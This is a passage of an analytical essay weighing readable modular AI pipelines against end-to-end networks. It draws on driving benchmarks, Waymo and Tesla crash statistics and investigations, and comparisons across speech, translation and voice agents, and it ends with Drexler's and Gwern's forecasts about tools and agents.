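*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compiles closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive for its own system, BevAD, and rival systems. Some of these scores appear below. Most of the systems learned by copying either PDM-Lite, an automated driver that follows rules, or Think2Drive, one that learned by trial and error. Both drivers read the simulator's record of every object, so neither has to recognise objects itself.

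| System | Readable tasks in training | Driver it copied | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BevAD-M | Objects | PDM-Lite | 88.1 | 72.7% |
| BridgeDrive | Objects, map, image regions, depth | PDM-Lite | 86.9 | 72.3% |
| HiP-AD | Objects, map | Think2Drive | 86.8 | 69.1% |
| SimLingo | Language | PDM-Lite | 85.1 | 67.3% |
| BevAD-S | Objects | PDM-Lite | 80.6 | 55.3% |
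| Hydra-NeXt | None | Think2Drive | 73.9 | 50.0% |
| UniAD | Objects, map | Think2Drive | 45.8 | 16.4% |

The top three systems all learned to detect objects, and the one system with no readable task is well behind them. But UniAD, which also has readable tasks, comes last. Depending on which rows of the table one compares, readable tasks could appear to improve performance or greatly reduce it.

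UniAD's readable tasks explain less of its low score than they seem to. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often discards a model's steering and aims the car at the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames. When they disabled this behaviour and reran UniAD on a ten-route subset, its driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76. VAD, which has a similar chain of perception, prediction and planning, went from 52.37 to 52.49. A dummy system that ignored its sensors and drove along the route at 5 metres a second scored 48.57.

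The test had therefore overstated UniAD's performance, but a similar readable design did not do worse once the help was removed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that UniAD handles perception and prediction well but that its planner makes little use of the results. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) supports that diagnosis. Changing only UniAD's planning component, with the same training objective, raised its score on the ten routes from 40.50 to 59.44. UniAD's weakness seems to come from how its planner uses information about the scene, not from making that information readable to people.

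Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also reran eight systems on all 220 routes. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, had the highest driving score, 96.6, but it was given a perfect object list, which no real car has. The best system that used sensors, TFv6, scored 94.5.

Nebot and Berrio Perez say that by 2024 and 2025 end-to-end networks had begun to beat modular stacks on performance and passenger comfort. Bench2Drive can't be used to check the comfort claim, because its comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across the eight systems, the correlation between comfort score and time spent standing still was 0.97, and UniAD and VAD got the highest comfort scores because they kept getting stuck.

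### How much detail should reach the planner?

Elluswamy's strongest argument against a readable interface was that it discards information the planner might need. Holtz and colleagues tested a related question by varying how much of the scene their planner received. BevAD turns its camera images into a learned overhead map divided into 10,000 cells. With access to every cell, the planner completed 36.4 per cent of the routes successfully. When the team cut off the sides of the map and merged the rest into 375 larger patches, the planner completed 57.4 per cent. The open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres.

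Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner with the full map had memorised irrelevant landmarks. In one case, it attended strongly to a red light but still drove through it. Compressing the map further, to 240 patches, brought the success rate back down to 40.9 per cent. So an interface that discards information can improve driving, up to a point. But BevAD's patches are learned numbers that people can't read, and the result doesn't show that an object list would discard the right information.

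BevAD's object detector is also less useful for inspection than the table suggests, because the planner doesn't use its output. In this respect it resembles Tesla's auxiliary pictures. Holtz and colleagues dropped UniAD's other readable tasks because in early trials those tasks added a lot of running time without clearly improving the driving.

Zhang and colleagues used two perception modules purely as teachers and discarded both before the system drove. One module labelled regions of the image such as sky, road and vehicles. The other detected objects, which helped the network to group scenes that called for similar driving. On a harder version of NAVSIM with disturbed starting positions, the object teacher raised DrivoR's score from 46.3 to 47.7, but the same teacher lowered the scores of four planners with an older type of image network by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

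If that method holds up, a company can train on tasks with readable outputs to improve performance, then ship a car without those outputs. Some designers may not want the tasks even in training. *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that DrivoR left out dense occupancy prediction for efficiency. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tried adding detection, depth and image labelling back to a planner that had learned to rank risks, and concluded that the risk training already gave the planner enough understanding of the scene.

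### A readable number that prevented crashes

The clearest closed-loop evidence for a readable output comes from a much humbler system. Gao and colleagues started with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance product, and retrained 5 per cent of its parameters to follow routes through junctions. Their version, Lao Siji, came third in Nvidia's 2026 AlpaSim challenge. The network proposes a path and also estimates what the vehicle ahead is doing. A hand-written layer then sets the target speed:

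target speed = min(planned speed, safe speed for the bend, safe speed behind the vehicle ahead)

If those three speeds are 12, 10 and 6 metres a second, the car's target speed is 6. Without the last term, the target would be 10 and the car would close in on the vehicle in front.

Gao and colleagues removed that term and reran 433 scenes. Front collisions that were the car's fault rose from 15 scenes (3.5 per cent) to 76 (17.6 per cent). The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.15 from about 0.91. Without the term, the system lost its lead and was level with its nearest rival, a learned planner that does not estimate the vehicle ahead.

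These results suggest that a company would be unwise to drop this readable number to save money. But Gao and colleagues relied on the rule for braking and never trained the network to brake, and they say they didn't test whether it could learn to. A network trained to brake might have lost much less performance without the number. The rule also responds only to vehicles ahead, so it does nothing about pedestrians, and in some of the remaining collisions the car hit crossing traffic while turning left.

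The wider comparison shows that a system's score on one benchmark can be a poor guide to its score on another. DrivoR had the highest NAVSIM score of the systems compared, 93.7, but scored only 0.35 in AlpaSim. Lao Siji scored 88.5 on NAVSIM and 0.91 in AlpaSim. The reversal is partly due to training, since Lao Siji had been trained in AlpaSim and DrivoR hadn't. UniAD, the most modular of the learned planners compared, hadn't been trained in AlpaSim either and scored 0.12 there.

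### More data, on one curve

If Sutton is right, designs built on human concepts will fall behind as data and computing power grow. A test would require training an inspectable system and an uninspectable one on increasing amounts of the same data and comparing how quickly their performance improves.

The widest range of data is in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which trained a camera-based system on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving and tested it in both open and closed loop. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) sums up the trend as roughly log-linear, which means

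score ≈ α + β · log₂(hours)

Each doubling of the data adds about the same amount, β, to the score. Going from 16 hours to 32 helps about as much as going from 4,096 to 8,192, although the second step needs 256 times as much extra driving. The full range, from 16 to 8,192 hours, covers nine doublings. Even 8,192 hours is tiny by commercial standards, since Tesla's cars, at 500 years of driving a day, could supply that much in under three minutes.

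The study scaled one end-to-end design and no modular system, so we can't tell from it whether a readable interface would lower α, a fixed performance loss, or β, a loss that grows with scale. The difference matters for the survival of inspectable designs because a company might tolerate a fixed gap for years, but a lower β would leave it further behind with every doubling of scale.

Holtz and colleagues provide a partial answer. They trained BevAD with two kinds of planner on five datasets, each about twice the size of the last. The version that predicts a single best plan began to improve more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. The version that uses diffusion to generate one of several plausible plans kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset. Both had learned to detect objects, so training on a readable task didn't stop the system from benefiting from more data. But the planner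 never had to depend on the object list, so Sutton could fairly reply that this wasn't the kind of human-designed interface he had in mind.

### Unequal data, rare events and repair time

Differences in training data can also determine which system scores higher. BevAD-S trained on the same set of routes as SimLingo and scored 4.4 points lower. BevAD-M, which has the same architecture as BevAD-S but trained on more routes, scored 3.0 points higher than SimLingo. Someone who saw only the final scores might attribute that lead to object detection, when it came from the extra training routes. It is similarly unclear whether Tesla's improvements since version 12 came from the architecture or from more data.

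*UniTeD* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It tested separate perception and planning against a version that learned both together on NAVSIM, and the joint version did better. This is good evidence for joint training, but it is little evidence on whether removing everything human-readable would also help.

None of these tests is large enough to measure rare failures. The 1,118 nuPlan scenes that Dauner and colleagues used last 15 seconds each, or less than five hours in total. A planner could pass all of them and, on ordinary statistical assumptions, still have a serious failure every hour and a half. Benchmark designers choose difficult moments, so an hour of testing reveals more than an hour of ordinary driving. But they can't include situations nobody has thought of, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz were worried about failures that happen once in a million hours.

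The benchmarks so far have measured only part of t, and they don't measure repair time, where modular stacks should have an advantage. Researchers could measure this by planting the same fault in a modular system and an end-to-end one, such as a tendency to overlook pedestrians beside white vans, and giving the crash recordings to two equally skilled teams. The time each team took to find the cause, fix it and show that nothing else had broken would measure b, the company's own benefit from inspection.

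## Crash records and crash investigations

Benchmarks are too short to measure rare failures, but Waymo's and Tesla's cars have now driven far enough to produce useful crash statistics. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Tesla's customers had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on and a driver responsible for supervising it, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

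### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. It counts every crash in a category, whoever was at fault.

| Crash category | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
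| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The ranges in the table are Poisson intervals, a standard choice for rare events, calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply. Waymo shows its own confidence intervals as error bars on graphs. The range for serious injuries is wide because the count is only about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. A fleet that averaged anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three.

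The ranges also depend on the human benchmark being right. It comes from police reports, and NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for time of day because the mileage records are annual averages.

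The method comes from peer-reviewed papers. The first, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was based on about three crashes, so the later rise to 0.67 may mean little. A second paper by the same group, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. In Waymo's latest figures, the improvement varies a lot by type. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169.

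David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that "we don't yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. This seems too cautious for injury crashes on Waymo's streets, since the human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference between the two rates. It is fair for fatal crashes, which Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to assess separately. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

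### Tesla's supervised and driverless miles

Tesla's largest set of figures covers customers who supervise the software. Drive Tesla Canada reports 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. In its European submission, Tesla says the rate of major collisions is 40 to 69 per cent lower, depending on the type of road, than for manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

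The robotaxi figures look much worse, but they are not measured the same way as the figure for human drivers. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in Austin between the launch in June 2025 and mid-January 2026, over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Robotaxi companies must report any contact that damages property, however slight. Tesla derived its figure for human drivers by scaling up a national rate for serious crashes, using the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars.

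We also can't learn much about driverless operation from those 800,000 miles, because the cars still carried safety monitors. Even if Tesla's driverless cars had caused no injuries in their first million miles, their true rate could be as high as three injury crashes per million miles, which is close to Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin.

NHTSA is also considering a petition about these cars. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records an allegation, supported by three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. It lists no crashes.

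### One crash count, three baselines

Tesla's supervised figures show how much depends on the comparison. The rate for FSD is 830 ÷ 4,400 million miles, or 0.19 major collisions per million miles. The reduction is

1 − (FSD rate ÷ baseline rate)

and Internet Info Agency (2026) gives three baselines that Tesla has published:

| Baseline | Miles per major collision | Collisions per million miles | Reduction with FSD |
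|---|---|---|---|
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 | 1.52 | 88% |
| Manually driven Teslas without active safety features | 860,000 | 1.16 | 84% |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 2,180,000 | 0.46 | 59% |

Based on the same 830 collisions, FSD appears about eight times safer than the average American car and 2.4 times safer than a similar Tesla with a human driving. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct", but it may still be skewed, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on and may choose easier roads or better weather.

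In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised the national comparison (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They object that Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag deployed in its own cars, then compares them with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category. The average American car is also older than the average Tesla. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the crash, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD eight seconds before a crash, the crash belongs in NHTSA's records but not in Tesla's FSD statistics. Tesla replies that, of the federal samples it considered, the tow-away sample matches its major collisions most closely, but it concedes that the national estimate has limitations.

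Waymo's data illustrate how mismatched categories can distort a comparison. Airbags deployed 0.05 times per million miles in Waymo's own cars and 0.29 times in any vehicle involved. Comparing the smaller figure with the benchmark for any vehicle would have shown a 97 per cent reduction instead of 82 per cent. The age of the human-driven cars used for comparison seems to matter less for Waymo. In an insurance study over 25 million miles, its property damage claims were 88 per cent below those of all human-driven vehicles and 86 per cent below those of recent models.

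### Why crash rates can't isolate the architecture

Waymo's readable modules and validation layer could explain its better crash record, but so could other differences between Waymo and Tesla. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, detailed maps, remote staff who can advise them, and a restricted service area. Tesla's system uses only cameras, and customers use it on highways and city streets across the country. Waymo also combines every software release in its totals, because splitting the miles by release would make the estimates less certain. We therefore can't use its record to judge whether merging modules made its own cars safer.

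Human supervision makes Tesla's customer figures especially hard to interpret:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to correct

If the software made a dangerous error every 5,000 miles and drivers failed to correct one in 1,000, there would be one crash every five million miles, which is close to Tesla's figure. The crash rate would be the same if the software made a dangerous error every 2,500 miles and drivers failed to correct one in 2,000.

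A better test would compare Tesla's crash rates before and after early 2024, when version 12 replaced the hand-written code for city driving. Sensors, owners and roads changed much less than the software did in that period. Highway driving still used the old software until October 2024, so it could serve as a control. Researchers would need the software version in each crash and the miles driven on each version. But Tesla redacts the version in its public crash reports, and the federal reporting rule doesn't require companies to report those miles.

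NHTSA may be able to make a rough version of this comparison. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla to provide monthly miles with FSD engaged and the software version in every incident that might involve a traffic violation. If Tesla supplied both, NHTSA could check whether those incidents became more or less frequent after the change, though it would have to account for new software reaching customers in stages.

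### What the logs showed in Tempe

Inspectability may be easier to value after a crash, when somebody needs to know what went wrong. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was a modular stack, and its logs allowed the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, to reconstruct what each part had done. The board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives this sequence:

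- **5.6 seconds before impact.** The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 2.7 seconds.** Using lidar, the software switched several times between "vehicle" and "other".
- **2.6 seconds.** It classified her as a bicycle.
- **1.5 seconds.** It changed back to "other", placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her.
- **1.2 seconds.** It classified her as a bicycle again, now fully in the car's path. It then held back its response for one second, a delay that Uber had added to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms.
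- **0.2 seconds.** The car began to slow and sounded an alert.

The Uber test car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Its logs show that the sensors had detected her. They also let investigators distinguish several design faults in the software. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also didn't account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and it delayed emergency braking. Engineers could fix each fault separately. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

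The readable interface also contributed to the failure. The software's forecast of Herzberg's path depended on how it labeled her, and none of its labels suited a woman pushing a bicycle. A network that passed learned numbers to its planner might have kept the fact that something was moving left at walking pace, without having to identify it. The Tempe crash therefore supports both Elluswamy's complaint about interfaces and Koopman's wish to have something to read.

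Uber had logs of this kind throughout its testing, but they didn't prevent the crash. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the safety operator, who was looking at her phone, and it could establish that from in-car video and phone records, without the software logs. The logs mattered for the repairs and for the board's criticism of how Uber managed risk.

### What investigators can learn about Tesla's software

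The NTSB is now investigating a fatal crash involving Tesla's newer software. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that on 19 June 2026, a Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight past the end of a residential street and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing someone inside. FSD was engaged, but data recovered from the car showed that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

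Investigators established this from a record of the pedals, without having to understand the network. The preliminary findings don't include the path FSD had planned or the driver's reason for accelerating, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. But for a supervised product, the first question about responsibility is usually who was in control, and investigators can often answer it with data from an ordinary recorder.

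NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driving software on 7 October 2025. The agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of them, cars ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. In six crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light. In at least some incidents, the car had apparently stopped first. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that engineers could reproduce the fault by driving there, even if they can't read the network. Tesla has since taken action at that junction.

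In December 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It wanted details much like those in the log from Tempe: how the system had perceived and classified traffic lights, signs and lane markings, whether it was right, whether what it perceived conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do.

A complete answer would still be weaker evidence than the Tempe log. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's network can display a traffic light without using the display to drive. If the log showed a red light and the car went anyway, that would suggest a planning error in a modular stack. In Tesla's network, the numbers that produced the driving action might have represented the light as green, or the light on the next street might have influenced them more than this one did. Engineers could replay the approach, changing one light at a time,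 to try to find what makes the car go, but they still might not know which other junctions would have the same effect.

The investigation has moved slowly. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that in January Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, because its keyword searches returned so many irrelevant ones. Tesla expected to process about ten incidents a week for the most detailed questions. NHTSA's letter cited 80 complaints and reports, which would take eight weeks at that rate if each described a separate incident. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the investigation was still open, along with two other federal inquiries into FSD. The slow pace isn't good evidence against end-to-end networks, since the NTSB took 20 months to finish its Tempe report even though it had readable logs.

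Another of these inquiries, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), identifies nine crashes in glare, dust and other poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so investigators could learn something about what the system had detected. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

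The older modular software, not the end-to-end network, was probably driving in the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023, before customers began to receive version 12. The sensors may be a larger problem than the architecture. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA demands everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras. NHTSA also asks for annotated video and drawings of the car's planned path before each crash, including the relevant road users.

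### Redacted records and unreadable networks

The public knows much less than NHTSA does. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026), Electrek's Fred Lambert calculates that Tesla has redacted the crash description in 99.9 per cent of its driver-assistance reports. Tesla also usually redacts the software version and whether the car was on a road where the system was meant to work. It calls these details confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

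Lambert matches the remaining fields, such as the city, time and speed, to local news. One match was an August 2026 crash in Vineland, New Jersey, where a Tesla crossed the median and killed an oncoming driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla's federal report listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further matches. These matches show that driver assistance was on, but not whether it caused the crash or whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system.

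NHTSA has access to more, but it can't always share it. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says that Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire response in one exchange about the poor-visibility crashes, so there was no public version. Some information reaches the agency late or not at all. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. In the visibility inquiry, Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

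| Question after a crash | Tempe | Tesla's recent software | Main obstacle with Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was controlling the car? | Established | Established in Katy | Few, if the data survive |
| Which software version was driving? | Established | Tesla should know | Redaction, for the public |
| What had the system detected? | Established from logs | Partly established in some crashes | Missing data and redaction |
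| Did that detection determine the action? | Largely traceable through the modules | Needs replay tests | The network |

Only the last row describes a problem that a more readable architecture would solve. Tesla could remove much of the difficulty in the second and third rows by keeping better records and publishing them, without changing the network.

The network can't be the reason for the redactions either, because Tesla was already removing crash descriptions when its cars still ran the modular stack. Lambin and Raizonville's model predicts that a firm facing audits may make its algorithm harder to understand. Tesla's reports suggest that a firm can more easily leave the algorithm alone and withhold the records. With the same redactions, a modular stack would help Tesla's engineers fix faults sooner, but outsiders would still have to match crash reports to local news stories.

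## Other AI pipelines: speech, translation and software agents

Developers of speech recognition and machine translation began replacing chains of separate parts with a single network around 2016, before Tesla did. Makers of voice assistants are partway through a similar change. Mistakes in these products rarely kill anyone, so their makers had less reason than a robotaxi company to pay for parts they could inspect.

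### Speech recognition

A conventional speech recogniser had three main parts, which engineers trained separately. An acoustic model turned sound into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. A pronunciation model turned phonemes into words, and a language model judged which sequences of words were likely. Expert linguists curated the pronunciation model, according to *A Survey on State-of-the-art Deep Learning Applications and Challenges* (2024). If the recogniser kept getting a surname wrong, an engineer could find its entry in the pronunciation dictionary and correct it.

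Early speech recognisers built as a single network still worked better with a separate component. Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, tested a network that turned recordings directly into characters. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, was 10.6 per cent on recordings of *Wall Street Journal* text. Adding back a separate language model cut this to 6.7 per cent, although the combination tended to produce incomplete transcripts.

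A year later, *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Chiu, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) reported that a single network, trained on 12,500 hours of voice searches, had outperformed Google's conventional production system. The first version had an error rate of 9.2 per cent, against 6.7 for the conventional system, so an engineer comparing the two at that point would have kept the pipeline. Changes to the network's structure reduced the rate to 8.0 per cent, and better training methods reduced it to 5.8. One of these methods, training the network directly to reduce the expected number of wrong words, took it past the conventional system.

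The new network had no pronunciation dictionary. Chiu and colleagues compare one end of it to an acoustic model and the other to a language model, but no phonemes pass between them for an engineer to read. To fix the surname, the engineer would probably have to find more recordings of people saying it and train the network again. The network was also much smaller, taking up 0.4 gigabytes compared with 7.2 for the parts it replaced.

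One separate part survived, an 80-gigabyte language model that re-ranked each system's best guesses. It lowered the new network's error rate from 5.8 to 5.6 per cent. The model could learn from huge amounts of text with no matching audio, which the single network couldn't use. A module may therefore survive a switch to end-to-end training if it can use data that the rest of the system can't.

### Machine translation

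Phrase-based translation systems split a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations in a table, and used a language model to help choose among them and put them in order. An engineer could trace a mistranslated phrase to its entry in the table. Neural systems turn the whole sentence into a learned numerical representation and generate the translation from that, without a phrase table.

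*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the neural system made about 60 per cent fewer translation errors than Google's phrase-based system on several popular language pairs, as judged by people comparing the translations side by side. In *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017), annotators marked individual errors and found 54 per cent fewer in the neural system's output than in the basic phrase-based system's. Neural systems had also done significantly better in eight of the nine language directions they entered in a 2016 competition.

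This is better evidence than Tesla has published for its own switch, because people judged both designs on the same task and several groups got similar results. With translation, anyone who reads both languages can still take as long as they like to compare the output with the original, while nobody has that much time to check a steering command.

### Voice assistants and the written transcript

In many voice assistants, one part turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another part reads it aloud. A direct speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without requiring text in between. *Voice Agents* (2026) lists the drawbacks of the three-part chain as delay, errors that carry over from one stage to the next, and the loss of tone of voice and overlapping speech. Elluswamy made much the same complaint about object lists.

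*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compares two chains with OpenAI's direct model, GPT-Live. The agents negotiated freight prices in Spanish with a program that played recordings of a haulier. In a separate set of 15 calls per system, the haulier sometimes said "ok" or "uh-huh" while the agent was talking, as people do to show they are listening.

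| Measure | Pipecat chain | LiveKit chain | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for an answer | 2.62 s | 3.09 s | 2.44 s |
| Word error rate of the transcript | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Error rate on sums of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Calls where an "ok" over the agent became an agreement | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The last row shows that a text interface can lose the timing of speech. A transcript containing only "ok" doesn't record that the haulier said it halfway through the agent's sentence, so the language model may treat it as a yes. The counts are small, all the recordings came from one speaker, and both chains used their default settings for interruptions, which engineers could change.

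The direct model's speed advantage is less clear. The gap between GPT-Live and the Pipecat chain could be due to chance, and much of LiveKit's extra delay came from sending audio to a server and back. Using a software tool to look up or record something added about a second in all three systems, more than any difference between them.

Popoca Moran and colleagues could find out much more about the causes of delay in the chains than in GPT-Live. In 31 per cent of LiveKit's responses, the part that detects the end of a turn classified the haulier's turn as unfinished, so the system waited 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 0.6. An engineer could adjust or replace that part. For GPT-Live, they could separate the model's delay from the time added by the trip through OpenAI's service, but they couldn't divide the model's delay into stages.

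GPT-Live also supplies a transcript, but separately from its reply, so the transcript could have the right price while the model acts on a wrong one. Tesla's auxiliary pictures have the same limitation. In a chain, the language model receives only the transcript, so an engineer who finds a wrong price there has found the fault. To compare what the agents had understood, one of the researchers read their replies to a haulier who said eighteen thousand and then corrected it to eighteen thousand five hundred.

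A larger comparison, *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), favours chains on some measures. It tested 12 systems on simulated customer-service calls. A call passed on accuracy if the agent completed the task, followed the company's policies and spoke details such as confirmation codes correctly. It passed on experience if the agent replied at the right moments, kept the conversation moving and didn't talk for too long. The most accurate chain passed 50 per cent of calls on accuracy but under 1 per cent on experience, mainly because it was slow. The best direct model, GPT-Realtime-1.5, passed 47 per cent on accuracy and 57 per cent on experience.

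A chain with the same speech recogniser but a smaller language model and a different voice passed 21 per cent on accuracy and 11 per cent on experience. A buyer can thus trade accuracy for speed by swapping parts, the kind of option Clark and Baldwin described. The transcripts also helped to locate a weakness in handling names, codes and dates. Chains that transcribed these more accurately completed far more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93 across the seven chains. When callers had a French accent, the chains' average task completion rate fell by 10 percentage points, while no direct model became significantly less accurate.

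Direct models broke company policy in more conversations, by 25 percentage points on average. Bogavelli and colleagues warn that this comparison may be unfair, because a system that fails early has fewer chances to break a rule.

Other results depend on the task. *ChipChat* (2025) cites several studies in which chains of strong components were more accurate than direct models, and it reduces the delay of such chains by letting their stages overlap. By contrast, *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering* (2026) reports that its direct method scored 80.0 out of 100 in 238 milliseconds, while the best-scoring chain scored 79.1 in 625 milliseconds.

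Some buyers keep the chain because they want control over where it runs. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) measured about 755 milliseconds before a chain began to speak and about 702 for a direct model. But that direct model was available only through its maker's cloud service, and the version that a company could run entirely on its own machines took 146 seconds. The tutorial recommends the chain because a company can host all of it, connect it reliably to other software and change one component at a time. The chain's extra delay of about 53 milliseconds is small, and buyers who choose it for these features also get a system they can inspect.

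A company can also check an agent's actions without keeping a transcript. In the freight test, every agent had to submit its price to a separate tool before saying it. The tool rejected any price above 21,000 pesos, a limit the agent did not know. GPT-Live, the direct model, used the same tool as the chains. It handled speech recognition and voice generation itself, but still relied on a separate text model, gpt-4.1-mini, to use the tools.

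### Drexler's services and Gwern's agents

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler forecast that advanced AI would consist of many parts. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. Together they could do anything a single general AI could do. Drexler gave these reasons for expecting separate parts to last:

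- **Training.** A general system has many different jobs. It seemed implausible that the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving was to train one undivided system on rewards.
- **Transfer.** A part that learns its subject in depth can be useful elsewhere. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a car could borrow knowledge of them from a component that learned about people more widely.
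- **Testing.** Developers can test a stable component thoroughly, then reuse it.

Drexler accepted components whose inner workings people could not read. Developers could still limit what information such a component received and what it could do. He also acknowledged that if end-to-end training scaled up to very broad abilities, developers might no longer be able to identify and test separate functions.

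In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen had argued instead that AI systems that act for themselves will outcompete "tools" that only give people information. One reason was speed. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the pace. The other was that learning to act also makes a system better at thinking, because it can learn which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which outside resources to use. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thought "the pressure will always be there".

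Gwern's and Drexler's forecasts are less opposed than they sound when Gwern lists Drexler's report as arguing that narrow tools will win economically. Drexler counted agents among the services and thought that someone would probably build a general agent unless actively prevented. Gwern was also forecasting whether a person would approve each action, while Drexler was forecasting whether the system would have separate parts. A translation network is a tool with no readable parts, while a team of software agents can have many parts and no human supervisor.

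### Tools, routers and teams

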